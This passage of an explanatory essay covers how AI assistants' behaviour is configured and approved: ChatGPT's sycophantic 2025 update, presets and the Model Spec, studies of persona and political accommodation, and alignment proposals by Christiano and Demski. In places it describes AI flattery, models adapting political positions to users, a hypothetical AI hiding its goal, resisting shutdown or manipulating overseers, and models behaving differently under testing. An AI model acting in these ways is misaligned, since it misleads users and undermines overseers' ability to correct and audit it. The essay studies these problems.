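| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the ratings given right after the chat would have found the two assistants about equally good. Answers to the second question differed greatly between the two, even though participants were still judging one conversation, not a policy. So delayed feedback can correct some errors even when users don't choose between whole models.

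It works best when the outcome is clear and arrives soon. A customer can check the resolution of a television, but someone who leaves her husband on ChatGPT's advice may not know for years whether the advice was good, and will never see how staying would have turned out. The Claude users who kept their false beliefs might give the same high rating a year later, so a developer needs somebody else to check the answers they received.

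### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence consisted of testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This rule might well have stopped the April update. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase in which interested users could comment on a model before launch.

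OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates from then on, along with their known limitations. These announcements should make gradual changes easier for users to notice.

OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. In August 2025 it reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better ways to measure long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. That month it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model and listed less sycophancy among GPT-5's main advances.

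OpenAI was still under commercial pressure in October. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that month that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The flattering model had also done better on daily use in April, so a goal like this could lead OpenAI to repeat the mistake unless its testers can still stop a launch.

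## Choosing how an AI assistant behaves: presets, system prompts and models

The April 2025 update gave everyone on ChatGPT's default model the same flattering personality. By late 2026, users could choose among eight styles, adjust four other traits and write standing instructions. Each of these options, like the choice of model, is a behaviour configuration, a setting that changes how an AI assistant behaves across conversations.

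Most configurations work without any retraining. A language model writes its next answer on the basis of all the text in front of it, which includes the system prompt. If M is the model, s its standing instructions and x the conversation so far, the answer is

y = M(s, x)

M and s together make up the policy, so a new s gives the same model a different policy. (Models also pick their words partly at random, so strictly speaking the policy gives each possible answer a probability.)

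### One question under two system prompts

Suppose a company builds a running app on such a model and tries out two system prompts. One tells the model to keep users motivated and on their training plans. The other tells it to put users' long-term health before their race goals, and to ask about symptoms before giving advice. The same runner might then get these answers:

| What she asks about | Motivating prompt | Cautious prompt |
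|---|---|---|
| Her knee has hurt for two weeks and her half marathon is in a month | Suggests shorter runs on soft ground and says she can still make it | Asks whether the knee swells or locks, and tells her to stop running until someone has examined it |
| She slept four hours and has a long run tomorrow | Tells her to go but start slowly | Moves the run to the weekend |
| How many miles there are in 21.1 km | 13.1 | 13.1 |

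A thumbs-up for the first answer about her knee doesn't show which prompt she wants, because she may just be glad to hear that she can race. If she had compared the two prompts in January, while her knees were healthy, she would have been choosing the kind of advice to get once she was injured and didn't want to hear it.

The last row is there because a configuration doesn't have to change every answer. In OpenAI's example, a user who has chosen ChatGPT's Friendly style and asks for Python code gets ordinary code, without the chattiness.

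### What users can choose

The Daily Star's *How to customise ChatGPT's personality* lists seven preset styles besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. In December 2025 OpenAI added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Users can set each to "More", "Less" or "Default", according to iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT*. The presets and settings allow 8 × 3⁴ = 648 combinations without the user writing any instructions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* found that changes take effect instantly, and *Apply personality to all your chats*, a magazine guide, adds that they now apply to existing conversations as well as new ones.

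Custom instructions go further, because they can change what the assistant does as well as how it sounds. OpenAI suggests, for example, telling ChatGPT to ask questions when a request is unclear. The instructions apply to new conversations until the user changes or removes them. Anthropic, Google and xAI have also let users of Claude, Gemini and Grok save standing instructions.

If ChatGPT has stored a memory that a user likes serious, professional replies, that memory can weaken or override the Quirky style she picked later. The s in the formula combines OpenAI's system prompt, the preset, the custom instructions and the memories, so the user has written only part of it.

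Users get the most control from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for people who want to customize a model on their own computers or with a hosting service. Whoever runs one writes the whole system prompt and can retrain the model. But this takes equipment and skill that most ChatGPT users don't have.

It is unclear how many people use any of these settings. Komando (2026) claims in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that most people have never opened ChatGPT's tone settings, but gives no data. The claim would be consistent with MovieLens, where most users never switched algorithms.

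### Which behaviours a user may change

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which gives every instruction a level of authority. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 has five levels, and instructions at a higher level override those below:

| Level | What it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules, for example against contributing to catastrophic harm | Nobody, short of OpenAI rewriting the Spec |
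| System | Rules that OpenAI varies by product or by the user's age | OpenAI |
| Developer | Instructions from companies that build apps on the model | The developer |
| User | Requests from the person in the conversation, and defaults such as truthfulness | The user or developer, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Defaults such as tone and style | The user or developer, even by implication |

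The difference between the last two levels matters for flattery. OpenAI's example of a guideline is that the model shouldn't swear, which a user implicitly overrides when she asks it to talk like a realistic pirate. She hasn't also asked for false answers about sailing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", so a user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it explicitly.

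Training on thumbs-up ratings can produce this kind of drift. If the change requires an explicit instruction, it becomes a choice of policy that the user can notice and reverse.

OpenAI also promises that in ChatGPT, customization and personalization will never override anything above the guideline level. The Friendly style should therefore change an answer's tone but not its facts. It is less clear how the promise applies to custom instructions, because a user's explicit request can change user-level defaults.

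Developers' instructions take priority over users'. If the running app's prompt tells the model to keep people on their training plans and the injured woman asks for more caution, the model follows the developer's instruction unless it breaks one of OpenAI's rules. The Model Spec acknowledges that users may not know such instructions exist and that developers may have different goals from theirs. OpenAI still gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. Masnick's proposal for social networks relied on competition in much the same way. Competition protects the runner only if she can tell that the app is giving her worse advice than another one would.

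In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, which ask a model to do what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy of control fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). One rule, the model's duty to control and communicate the side effects of its actions, moved from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

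KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style would depend more on users' preferences. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted material, such as the instruction to love humanity, was never about style. Either way, OpenAI decides which traits count as style, and so which ones users can freely change, while the public can comment on the Spec but not vote on it.

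### Whether the instructions hold

The Model Spec describes a target that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully meet. Choosing a configuration does little for users if the model stops following it halfway through a conversation.

Recent models follow their instructions well in short conversations. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, used system prompts to make a version of GPT-5 act extroverted or introverted and argue for or against a proposition. They then had a language model read 50 conversations between the assistant and a simulated user, and it identified the assigned personality in 47 and the assigned opinion in all 50. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a similar finding by Bućan and colleagues that when the system prompt contains a persona, answers to political questionnaires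 depend on the persona and not on which model is used.

An assistant's behavior is harder to control in longer conversations. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2 drifted noticeably from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. Those models were much weaker than today's assistants, so current models may drift less. However, Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

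ChatGPT also shortens very long conversations before the model reads them. It keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what it left out. Someone who cares about a preference is therefore better off putting it in her custom instructions than mentioning it once at the start of a chat.

A different problem arises when the model follows the Spec exactly, because a user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. A novelist might tell ChatGPT to be blunt about her drafts, then, after a bad day, ask it to say only nice things about chapter three. ChatGPT would comply. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner avoids the temptation of a hamburger by choosing a vegetarian restaurant in the morning, but the novelist's earlier instruction leaves the tempting option available. MySky's sliders bind users a little more firmly, because later clicks can't outweigh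 them.

The October 2026 Spec partly remedies this. The model may point out that a user could regret something, such as sending an angry email, but it must not treat its guess about what she would later want as a decision she has already made. It could remind the novelist of her earlier instruction and then do what she now asks. That seems right for most people, because the later request is sometimes wiser.

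A user who wants to bind herself to a rule can do so with some programming. The Model Spec mentions people who build an app on the model and also use the app themselves. If the novelist puts her rule in the app's developer instructions, nothing she types later as a user overrides it, though she can still open ordinary ChatGPT.

### Preferring an assistant that agrees

Eder and colleagues wanted to know whether people like assistants that resemble them. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK, measured how extroverted they were and asked their opinion on one of five subjects, such as taxes on the rich or the value of space exploration. Each participant discussed the subject for three to five minutes with an assistant whose personality and opinion the researchers had assigned at random, and then rated it. The table shows how much higher the ratings were, in standard deviations, for each standard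 deviation of extra similarity:

| Rating | Similar opinion | Similar personality |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trust | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction | 0.16 | −0.05 |

People clearly preferred assistants that shared their opinions. Matching personalities did not raise ratings and may have lowered them slightly, because introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extroverts did. The researchers suggest that introverts may have found it tiring to keep the conversation going by themselves. A company that gave introverted users an introverted assistant would probably disappoint them.

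The participants did not choose their assistants. Each used only one, didn't know it had instructions to take a side, and judged it after a single conversation. The study therefore shows what people enjoy, which is closer to judging an output than to choosing a policy. Someone who enjoys agreement in one conversation might still decline a setting labelled "agrees with my politics".

The ratings are also a poor measure of the conversations' effect. Participants thought the assistants that agreed with them were more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Some of this change may be a statistical artefact, because people who give an extreme answer on one questionnaire tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever happens in between. In this design, that would look like persuasion by the opposing side. Still, a user who wants an assistant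 to test her opinions can't rely on how convincing it feels.

A further problem with menus of traits is that changing one trait may change others. In one check, the researchers told the model only to be more extroverted, but its answers to a personality questionnaire also came out as more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded. A user who sets enthusiasm to "More" may likewise get extra agreement she didn't ask for.

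### Choosing between companies' models

Switching to another company's assistant changes M itself. Timoneda argues that an assistant's political behaviour is best understood as a policy that determines, based on the topic and the information the system has about the user, whether the assistant answers, what position it takes and what it conveys when it declines. To measure these policies, Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. The scripted users differed only in their political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking their question.

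The systems behaved differently on abortion. OpenAI's GPT took a position with everyone and matched it to the user's. Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, while xAI's Grok accommodated conservatives but not liberals. All six systems accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every kind of user.

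A user can't discover this just by asking the assistants her own questions. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each ask GPT about abortion. Both get an answer they find sensible, and both may conclude that GPT is fair-minded. Neither sees that GPT told the other the opposite. The assistant that praises every business idea poses the same problem, because each answer looks fine and users can see the flaw in the policy only by comparing answers given to different people. A user could open a new account and pretend to hold the other view, but hardly anyone will.

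Some users would be happy with a policy like GPT's once they understood it. They might see it as tact, or as help putting their own views into words. Others want an assistant that tells everybody the same thing, and they can't express that preference by rating a single answer.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering update, from ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present GPT-5 as a simplification, a single system that switches between models automatically. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a companion or a creative partner. Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers select GPT-4o again. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice.

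OpenAI said at the time that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That was still many people, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and the share must have been higher among subscribers, who were the only ones able to choose it. But GPT-4o had been the default until August, and very few users selected it once it became a menu option.

The people who kept choosing GPT-4o have a strong claim to be taken seriously. They had used both models, and most had used GPT-4o for months. They paid for the choice and had to make it on purpose, so it was much more deliberate than a thumbs-up. Critics who call GPT-4o flattering may be describing only one of its traits. A novelist could have preferred its prose, and a lonely man may have known that it flattered him and liked it anyway, as people like a friend who is always on their side.

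There are also reasons to discount their choice. They made it after long use of a model that tended to confirm what they believed, including, presumably, their belief that it was good for them. Ashton and Franklin worry that a recommender system may shape the preferences by which people judge it, and the same may have happened here. Users' distress at losing the model doesn't show that it benefited them either, since people who give up cigarettes are also distressed.

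Both descriptions probably fit some users, and the protests can't show how many. To find out more, OpenAI could have let a random half of the remaining GPT-4o users keep the model for another six months, then compared the two groups on things the users themselves care about, such as time with friends, sleep, and decisions they regret. Asking former users a year later whether they still miss the model would not help much, because those who don't may have recovered from a dependence or just got used to a loss.

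OpenAI lets users choose how warm the assistant is, but not whether it encourages dependence. In October 2025 the company added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed it at the root level, so users can't turn it off, even if they think of the assistant as a companion. This overrides the choice of an adult who wants such a relationship and wouldn't be harmed by it. But a person who has become dependent on an assistant is badly placed to decide whether it should keep encouraging her dependence.

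### Different assistants for different people

The general case for configurable assistants is that people disagree about how an assistant should behave, so one trained to suit the average person serves many people badly. Researchers call the attempt to serve everyone pluralistic alignment. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions of it in 2024. A model can lay out the range of reasonable answers, take on whichever perspective the user asks for, or give answers that reflect how opinions are distributed in a population. System prompts and presets belong to the second version.

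Instead of asking people to choose settings, developers can have the model learn each person's preferences. They can save money by letting AI models guess which of two answers a person would prefer, but the guesses are better for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a limited number of real human judgements among people when AI supplies the rest. They prove that maximizing average accuracy can leave one group poorly represented, even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum.

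Suppose a developer can afford 100 real judgements, and each removes slightly more error if it comes from the majority than from a minority. If the developer cares only about average error, they will buy all 100 from the majority. Ding and colleagues' method instead gives extra weight to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. In their experiments, which used invented user profiles, buying real judgements for a fifth of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on true preferences.

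Custom instructions are a much easier way for a person with unusual preferences to get what she wants, provided that she knows what that is and can put it into words. Several Bonsai users had trouble doing this for a feed. An assistant can therefore use prediction for people who never open the settings and custom instructions for people whose preferences it predicts wrongly.

The main objection is that people may configure assistants in ways that harm themselves or others. If they like agreement as much as the participants in Eder and colleagues' study did, many could end up with assistants that confirm their opinions, and the researchers warn of groups living with different versions of reality. As with divisive feeds, each user might be content while public debate got worse. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues have argued for personalization within bounds, where the law sets limits for everyone,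 companies add their own, and users choose freely within both. The Model Spec has roughly this structure, and OpenAI sets most of the bounds.

Such bounds deal fairly well with dangerous requests but less well with an assistant's tendency to agree with its user. No single answer that agrees with a user about taxes breaks a rule, and adults are entitled to ask for help with one side of an argument. OpenAI requires users to ask explicitly for changes to objectivity, so if models follow the Spec, at least nobody gets a partisan assistant by accident. But Timoneda's results on abortion suggest that GPT adapts its position without being asked.

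### Harder to preview than a feed

A MovieLens user could get an idea of a new algorithm from one page of films, but a user who changes a system prompt sees only one answer to one question. TechRadar's reviewer turned several of ChatGPT's traits up to the maximum and told it that Christmas was a few days away. This test is good for showing how the settings change ChatGPT's tone, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT would respond to a bad investment plan or a mistaken belief about a friend, and a user may not bring it either of those for months.

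Companies could offer better previews of new settings. Before a change took effect, ChatGPT could show the answers to ten fixed questions under the old and new settings side by side. Some questions should present cases where flattery would do harm, such as a weak business idea or a confident factual error. OpenAI could adapt some from the much larger set of test scenarios it already has for checking its models against the Model Spec. Ten questions would miss rare failures, but users would learn more from them than from a label like "Candid".

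Even a well-tested configuration depends on a model that the company can change. When M changes and s stays the same, the user has a new policy that she didn't choose. This happens often. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and plans to retire it from ordinary chats on 23 December, less than six months later, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones.

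Smaller changes are easier to miss. Paying users can choose how long ChatGPT's reasoning models think before they answer. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the settings because users seemed to prefer faster responses, and accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting as well. People who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for more than three weeks, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

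On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans, but left the main model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Two people with identical custom instructions could therefore get different amounts of flattery depending on their plan. A user could detect such changes by saving a few test questions and asking them again after each update. Few people will do this, but consumer organisations could do it for them and publish the results.

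## Whether an overseer should approve actions or policies

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, have asked whether the people overseeing a powerful AI should approve its actions one at a time or approve the policy that produces them. A user who picks ChatGPT's Candid style can change her mind the next day, but people who oversee a more powerful AI, such as one that runs a company's computers, may be unable to undo a mistake. They may also understand the consequences of the AI's plans less well than it does.

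### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, described an AI called Arthur that estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour. Training on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in April 2025, only crudely resembles this, because those users rate answers in seconds.

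The usual alternative is to give the AI a goal and let it work out how to reach it. Christiano argues in *Abstract approval-direction* that specifying which futures are good might require people to evaluate worlds as strange to them as our world would be to the first farmers. To judge one action, Hugh, the overseer, needs to know only what Arthur, the AI, knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and Arthur's evidence suggests it is more likely to be in box A. Hugh can approve of opening A on that evidence without knowing where the diamond is.

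Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage with Arthur than with an AI that pursues a goal. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work and somebody notices. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide it, since people would correct it if they found out. An AI with a goal might also resist a shutdown order, because it could achieve more by continuing, but Arthur shuts down if Hugh would rate that highest.

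The drawback is that Arthur can't do better than Hugh can recognise. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that look good to Hugh, which may not be the best ones. Christiano proposes giving Hugh help from other approval-directed AIs, so that together they can judge what a somewhat smarter Arthur proposes.

The scheme also depends on how Hugh rates actions. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so Arthur crosses. Suppose Hugh instead gives −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for waiting beside a safe one, and keeps the other ratings the same. The expected rating is then −0.01 for crossing and about 0.9 for waiting, so Arthur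 waits. Hugh could also give a low rating to any crossing Arthur made without knowing the bridge was safe. He would still be rating a single action, but he would base the rating on the rule Arthur followed rather than on the outcome.

### Whether goals are easier to learn

Many researchers objected that an AI can learn goals more easily than it can learn which decisions people approve of. A goal is often simpler to describe than the right action in every situation. Data on what people want and on cause and effect are also plentiful, while feedback on an AI's individual decisions is hard to collect.

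Christiano replies in *Learn policies or goals?* with a thought experiment about someone trying to earn the approval of alien overseers. That person could sensibly watch the aliens, work out what they value and help them get it. An approval-directed AI can do the same with people, so it can use all the data a goal-directed AI would use. It needs only enough feedback on its own decisions to confirm that its overseers approve of actions that bring about what they want, which is a small amount. Because it treats the inferred goal as an approximation, it can depart from that goal whenever it predicts that people would object to the result.

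This is a good reply to the worry about data, but a weaker one to the worry about manipulation, which Christiano raises himself. An AI that searches for highly rated actions may find one whose description misleads or even unbalances the person reading it. In Christiano's set-up, this can happen when Hugh sees the proposal, before anyone carries it out, and some researchers consider the problem fatal. Hugh's long consideration is also partly hypothetical, because developers can train an AI only on judgements people have actually made. Christiano imagines a person working with AI assistants for something like a week, but leaves open whether the person would then be well enough informed.

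### Demski's policy alignment

In 2018 Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, proposed "policy approval", which he later renamed "policy alignment". He argued that an AI that had learned a person's values perfectly could still act in ways she would not want if it pursued those values according to its own beliefs, which might be better than hers. He thought the AI should use her beliefs as well as her values.

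In his formula, the worth of doing a in situation e is

Σ P(s | the AI does a in situation e) × U(s)

where s runs over all the ways the world might be, P(s | …) is how likely the human thinks each one is if the AI behaves that way, and U(s) is how much she values it. The AI does whatever has the highest total. The AI that Demski criticises uses the same U but replaces P with its own probabilities.

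One reason to keep P and U together is that people's choices don't reveal them separately. Suppose a homeowner treats the risk of a flooded cellar as a cost of $100 a year. She may think a flood has a 1% chance and would be as bad as losing $10,000, or that it has a 10% chance and would be as bad as losing $1,000. An AI that knows the true chance is 5% would value protection at $500 a year in the first case and $50 in the second, so it would buy her a pump costing $200 a year only in the first. Her other choices might help, but Demski cites a result by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker which implies that no amount of behaviour can completely separate P from U. An AI that follows her own judgement of the risk doesn't need to separate them.

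### The predictor and the box

In Demski's box example, which came up in his discussion with commenters, a predictor puts money in a box, and the AI can press a button to take either all of it or half. The predictor puts in $1,000 if it expects the AI to take half, and $10 otherwise.

| | The box holds $1,000 | The box holds $10 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI takes everything | $1,000 | $10 |
| The AI takes half | $500 | $5 |

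Taking everything yields twice as much as taking half, whatever is in the box. But if the predictor is always right, only two of these results are possible. An AI whose policy is to take everything gets $10, and one whose policy is to take half gets $500.

Demski supposes that the AI starts out with a proof of exactly what the predictor does, so it knows how much is in the box. It sees nothing to gain by leaving half, and takes everything. The predictor foresaw this, so the AI gets $10. The human has no such proof. As far as she can tell, the amount in the box depends on what kind of AI she has, and she would want one that takes half. So an AI that has exactly her values and knows more than she does earns her $490 less than one that follows the policy she would have chosen.

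The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability p, taking half yields 500p + 5(1 − p) on average and taking everything yields 10p + 1,000(1 − p), so taking half is better once p exceeds about 67%. But the human must believe the predictor is this good, and she must judge the policy without knowing what is in the box, because if somebody showed her the $10 first, she might well tell the AI to take it all.

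One commenter objected that the problem comes from the AI's starting knowledge, since a proof of what the predictor does already implies what the AI will do and leaves it nothing to decide. Without that proof, an AI that used its own beliefs and a better decision theory could also get the $500. Demski answered that the AI might not recognise that the proof implies its own behaviour. He added that it is hard to say how much knowledge to remove, because an AI that ignores too much behaves absurdly, and he thought the human's own beliefs were the natural place to stop. That seems a reasonable choice, but the example doesn't show that it is the only one.

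It also doesn't show that approving single actions must fail. Hugh will approve of taking everything if he asks what Arthur should do with a box that holds $10, but he will approve of taking half if he asks what sort of AI would have found $1,000 there. Christiano's design lets Hugh choose which question to ask, and Christiano considers it an advantage that nobody has to build a decision theory into the AI.

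Outside the thought experiment, people often care how others will react to a policy. A company that pays whenever hackers hold its data to ransom will attract more hackers. But an overseer who approves payments one at a time can account for the later attacks each payment would encourage. The box case is harder because the predictor has already acted and will not act again. Such cases are unusual among people but might be less unusual for AI systems, since anyone with a copy of the software can test what it would do before dealing with it.

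### Mistaken beliefs

The obvious objection to Demski's proposal is that human beliefs are often wrong. Suppose an AI knows the winning lottery numbers but has no time to explain how it knows them. One commenter thought it should obviously buy the ticket. Demski replied that the AI would buy it if its owner trusted it on such matters, and that otherwise she would have no reason to want it to.

She needs to trust the AI very little to let it buy a lottery ticket. If a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, she should approve the policy of buying if she thinks the AI has a better than one in 500,000 chance of being right. Demski's more worrying case is a plan that the AI expects to turn out very well and people expect to turn out very badly, with no time to find out who is right. An AI that follows its own beliefs would carry out the plan, while one that follows Demski's formula would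 not, so people would lose the plan's benefits if the AI was right. When a plan could do irreversible harm, that possible loss seems worth accepting until people have good evidence that the AI's judgement is better than theirs.

An AI that uses human beliefs can still come up with ideas that no human could have had. If a manager trusts a planning program more than her own judgement, her beliefs imply that the AI should use the program, which can give her schedules she could never have worked out herself. Demski concedes that she may trust the wrong program.

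The AI could also try to change her beliefs by explaining its plan. A commenter pointed out that this would give it an incentive to manipulate her, the same problem Christiano's Hugh has with misleading proposals. Another commenter suggested a compromise that looks more practical than either extreme. The AI would act on its own beliefs about how to serve people's values, but stop and ask whenever this led it too far from what they would approve. Somebody would have to decide how much departure is allowed, and the rule would not help in Demski's emergency, where there is no time to ask.

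### Incoherent preferences and incomprehensible policies

Demski's formula assumes that the human has consistent probabilities and values. But real people want things like being encouraged to exercise without being forced to, and one commenter liked approval because it lets people express such wishes. Demski agreed, and said he had treated the simpler case first. Another commenter was too unsure of their own philosophical beliefs to want an AI to treat them as final. Demski similarly accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted the decision theory behind it, which he said was "not entirely".

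Inconsistency also makes the choice between actions and policies matter more. Christiano argues that if Hugh is coherent, a series of steps that he rates highly produces behaviour he would approve of. But suppose a bank manager approves the rule that her AI should freeze every suspicious transfer, then objects each time it freezes one belonging to a customer she knows. An AI that goes by her view of the rule would freeze those transfers, while one that goes by her view of each case would not. She may have been too strict when she approved the rule or too soft with the customers, and neither proposal gives the AI a way to tell which.

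Policies are also too big to examine. If a situation consisted of only ten yes-or-no facts and the AI had two possible actions, there would be 1,024 situations and 2^1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. The evidence an AI acts on may also contain parts that no human can follow. Demski suggested that the AI should choose among short, abstract descriptions of its policy. He was not satisfied with this, because a short computer program can still be impossible to understand and it is unclear what would make a description of a policy correct.

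### Learning from comparisons of whole policies

Roboticists had begun to train robots on judgements of policies some years before Demski wrote. Akrour and colleagues introduced preference-based policy learning in 2011, and *APRIL* (2012) describes the method. A robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert says whether the demonstration is better than the best one so far. The robot then updates its model of the expert's preferences and picks a new policy to demonstrate, weighing how good it expects the policy to be against how different it is from earlier ones.

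The researchers had swarms of robots in mind. The expert can see whether a swarm is behaving well, but nobody knows what reward each robot should get for its own movements. A reader who tires of ten angry posts in a row also finds it hard to score any one of them.

However, the expert sees only a single run. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews a related method in which the software picks two promising policies, runs each from the same starting point and asks the expert which run was better. This makes the comparison fairer, but one run can still be lucky. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) therefore defines "policy comparison" as a judgement between two collections of runs, for example many car journeys by each of two drivers. An expert who watches many journeys is much less likely to miss a rare fault, such as jumping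 a red light on one journey in fifty.

RoboArena, a robot-testing project, ranks finished policies by many people's preferences between them. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), the comparisons are double-blind, which should prevent the sort of influence the name "Wizard" may have had on MovieLens.

The drawback is that each comparison provides little information. Finding the best of a million policies through either-or questions takes at least 20 answers, even if every question halves the field, and someone has to watch at least two runs for each answer. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* notes that learning a policy directly can require a lot of data for this reason, so other methods use the comparisons to estimate a score for runs or single steps. These methods learn more from each answer, but they work well only if scores can express what the expert wants. For the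 swarm, the researchers could at least score the run as a whole.

### Approving a written statement

A written statement of how an AI should behave is much easier to examine than a million runs, and many people can discuss it together. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, asking about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers kept principles that had support across groups with different opinions, and the resulting text overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic had written.

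Anthropic then trained a model on the result using a method like RLHF, except that an AI model compared the answers, guided by the written principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and it did about as well at language and mathematics.

The public approved a policy in words, and software turned those words into judgements of single answers. This avoids the fault in ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, because nobody was rewarding the answer that flattered them. But people can agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it requires. One of the public's principles favoured balanced information that reflects all sides. One voter might have had abortion in mind, where both sides deserve a hearing, and another might have wanted the same treatment for the claim that vaccines cause autism. Their votes would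 look identical, and the model that compares the answers would determine which interpretation applied.

Microsoft took a more traditional route with its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026. The company consulted experts before writing the text, then gave the public six weeks to comment, including on open questions such as how an AI should treat someone in a sensitive state, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The draft is 37 pages long, short enough to read in an evening, according to the page count in Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The public does not vote on the draft, and Microsoft decides what to do with the comments.

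The code ranks above the policies of organisations that deploy Microsoft's models, and those policies rank above users' preferences, much as in OpenAI's Model Spec. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide records of its actions from human auditors. When it works on its own, it must stop at an agreed point and get new permission before continuing. It must fail a task rather than seriously violate the code. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that some of these rules are specific enough to test. An auditor can check whether a model continued past its stopping point, but it is much harder to check whether it followed a principle like balance.

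### Whether the model follows the text

Someone who approves Microsoft's code approves a description of a policy, but the policy itself is whatever the trained model does. In September, no model had been trained on the draft. Microsoft plans to use a revised version, due towards the end of the year, for models developed in 2027 and later. Hennis notes that the company calls the code a north star, a phrase OpenAI also uses for its Model Spec, and does not present it as a guarantee of how its models behave today. The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the other companies' models that it hosts, so a customer who likes the code has to find out which model her product uses.

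Training on a text of principles can go wrong even if everyone is sincere. The model that applies the principles may misread them, and the assistant may learn to follow them only in the situations that came up in training. Someone therefore has to compare the assistant's behaviour with the text. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a way to automate this with AI models as judges. Its initial tests use a specification, model and judge from the same company, and later tests mix companies. When all three come from the same company, it can hardly blame a failure on a hostile judge. A pass is weaker evidence that the model follows the specification, because the judge may misunderstand the text in the same way.

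Tests on a sample can't show that a model always obeys. Suppose an auditor examines 3,000 randomly chosen actions and finds no violations. She can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. If the AI takes a million actions a day, there could still be up to 1,000 violations a day. A monitor that examined every action before it took effect and caught 90% of violations would let through no more than 100 of them. The auditor's figure also assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

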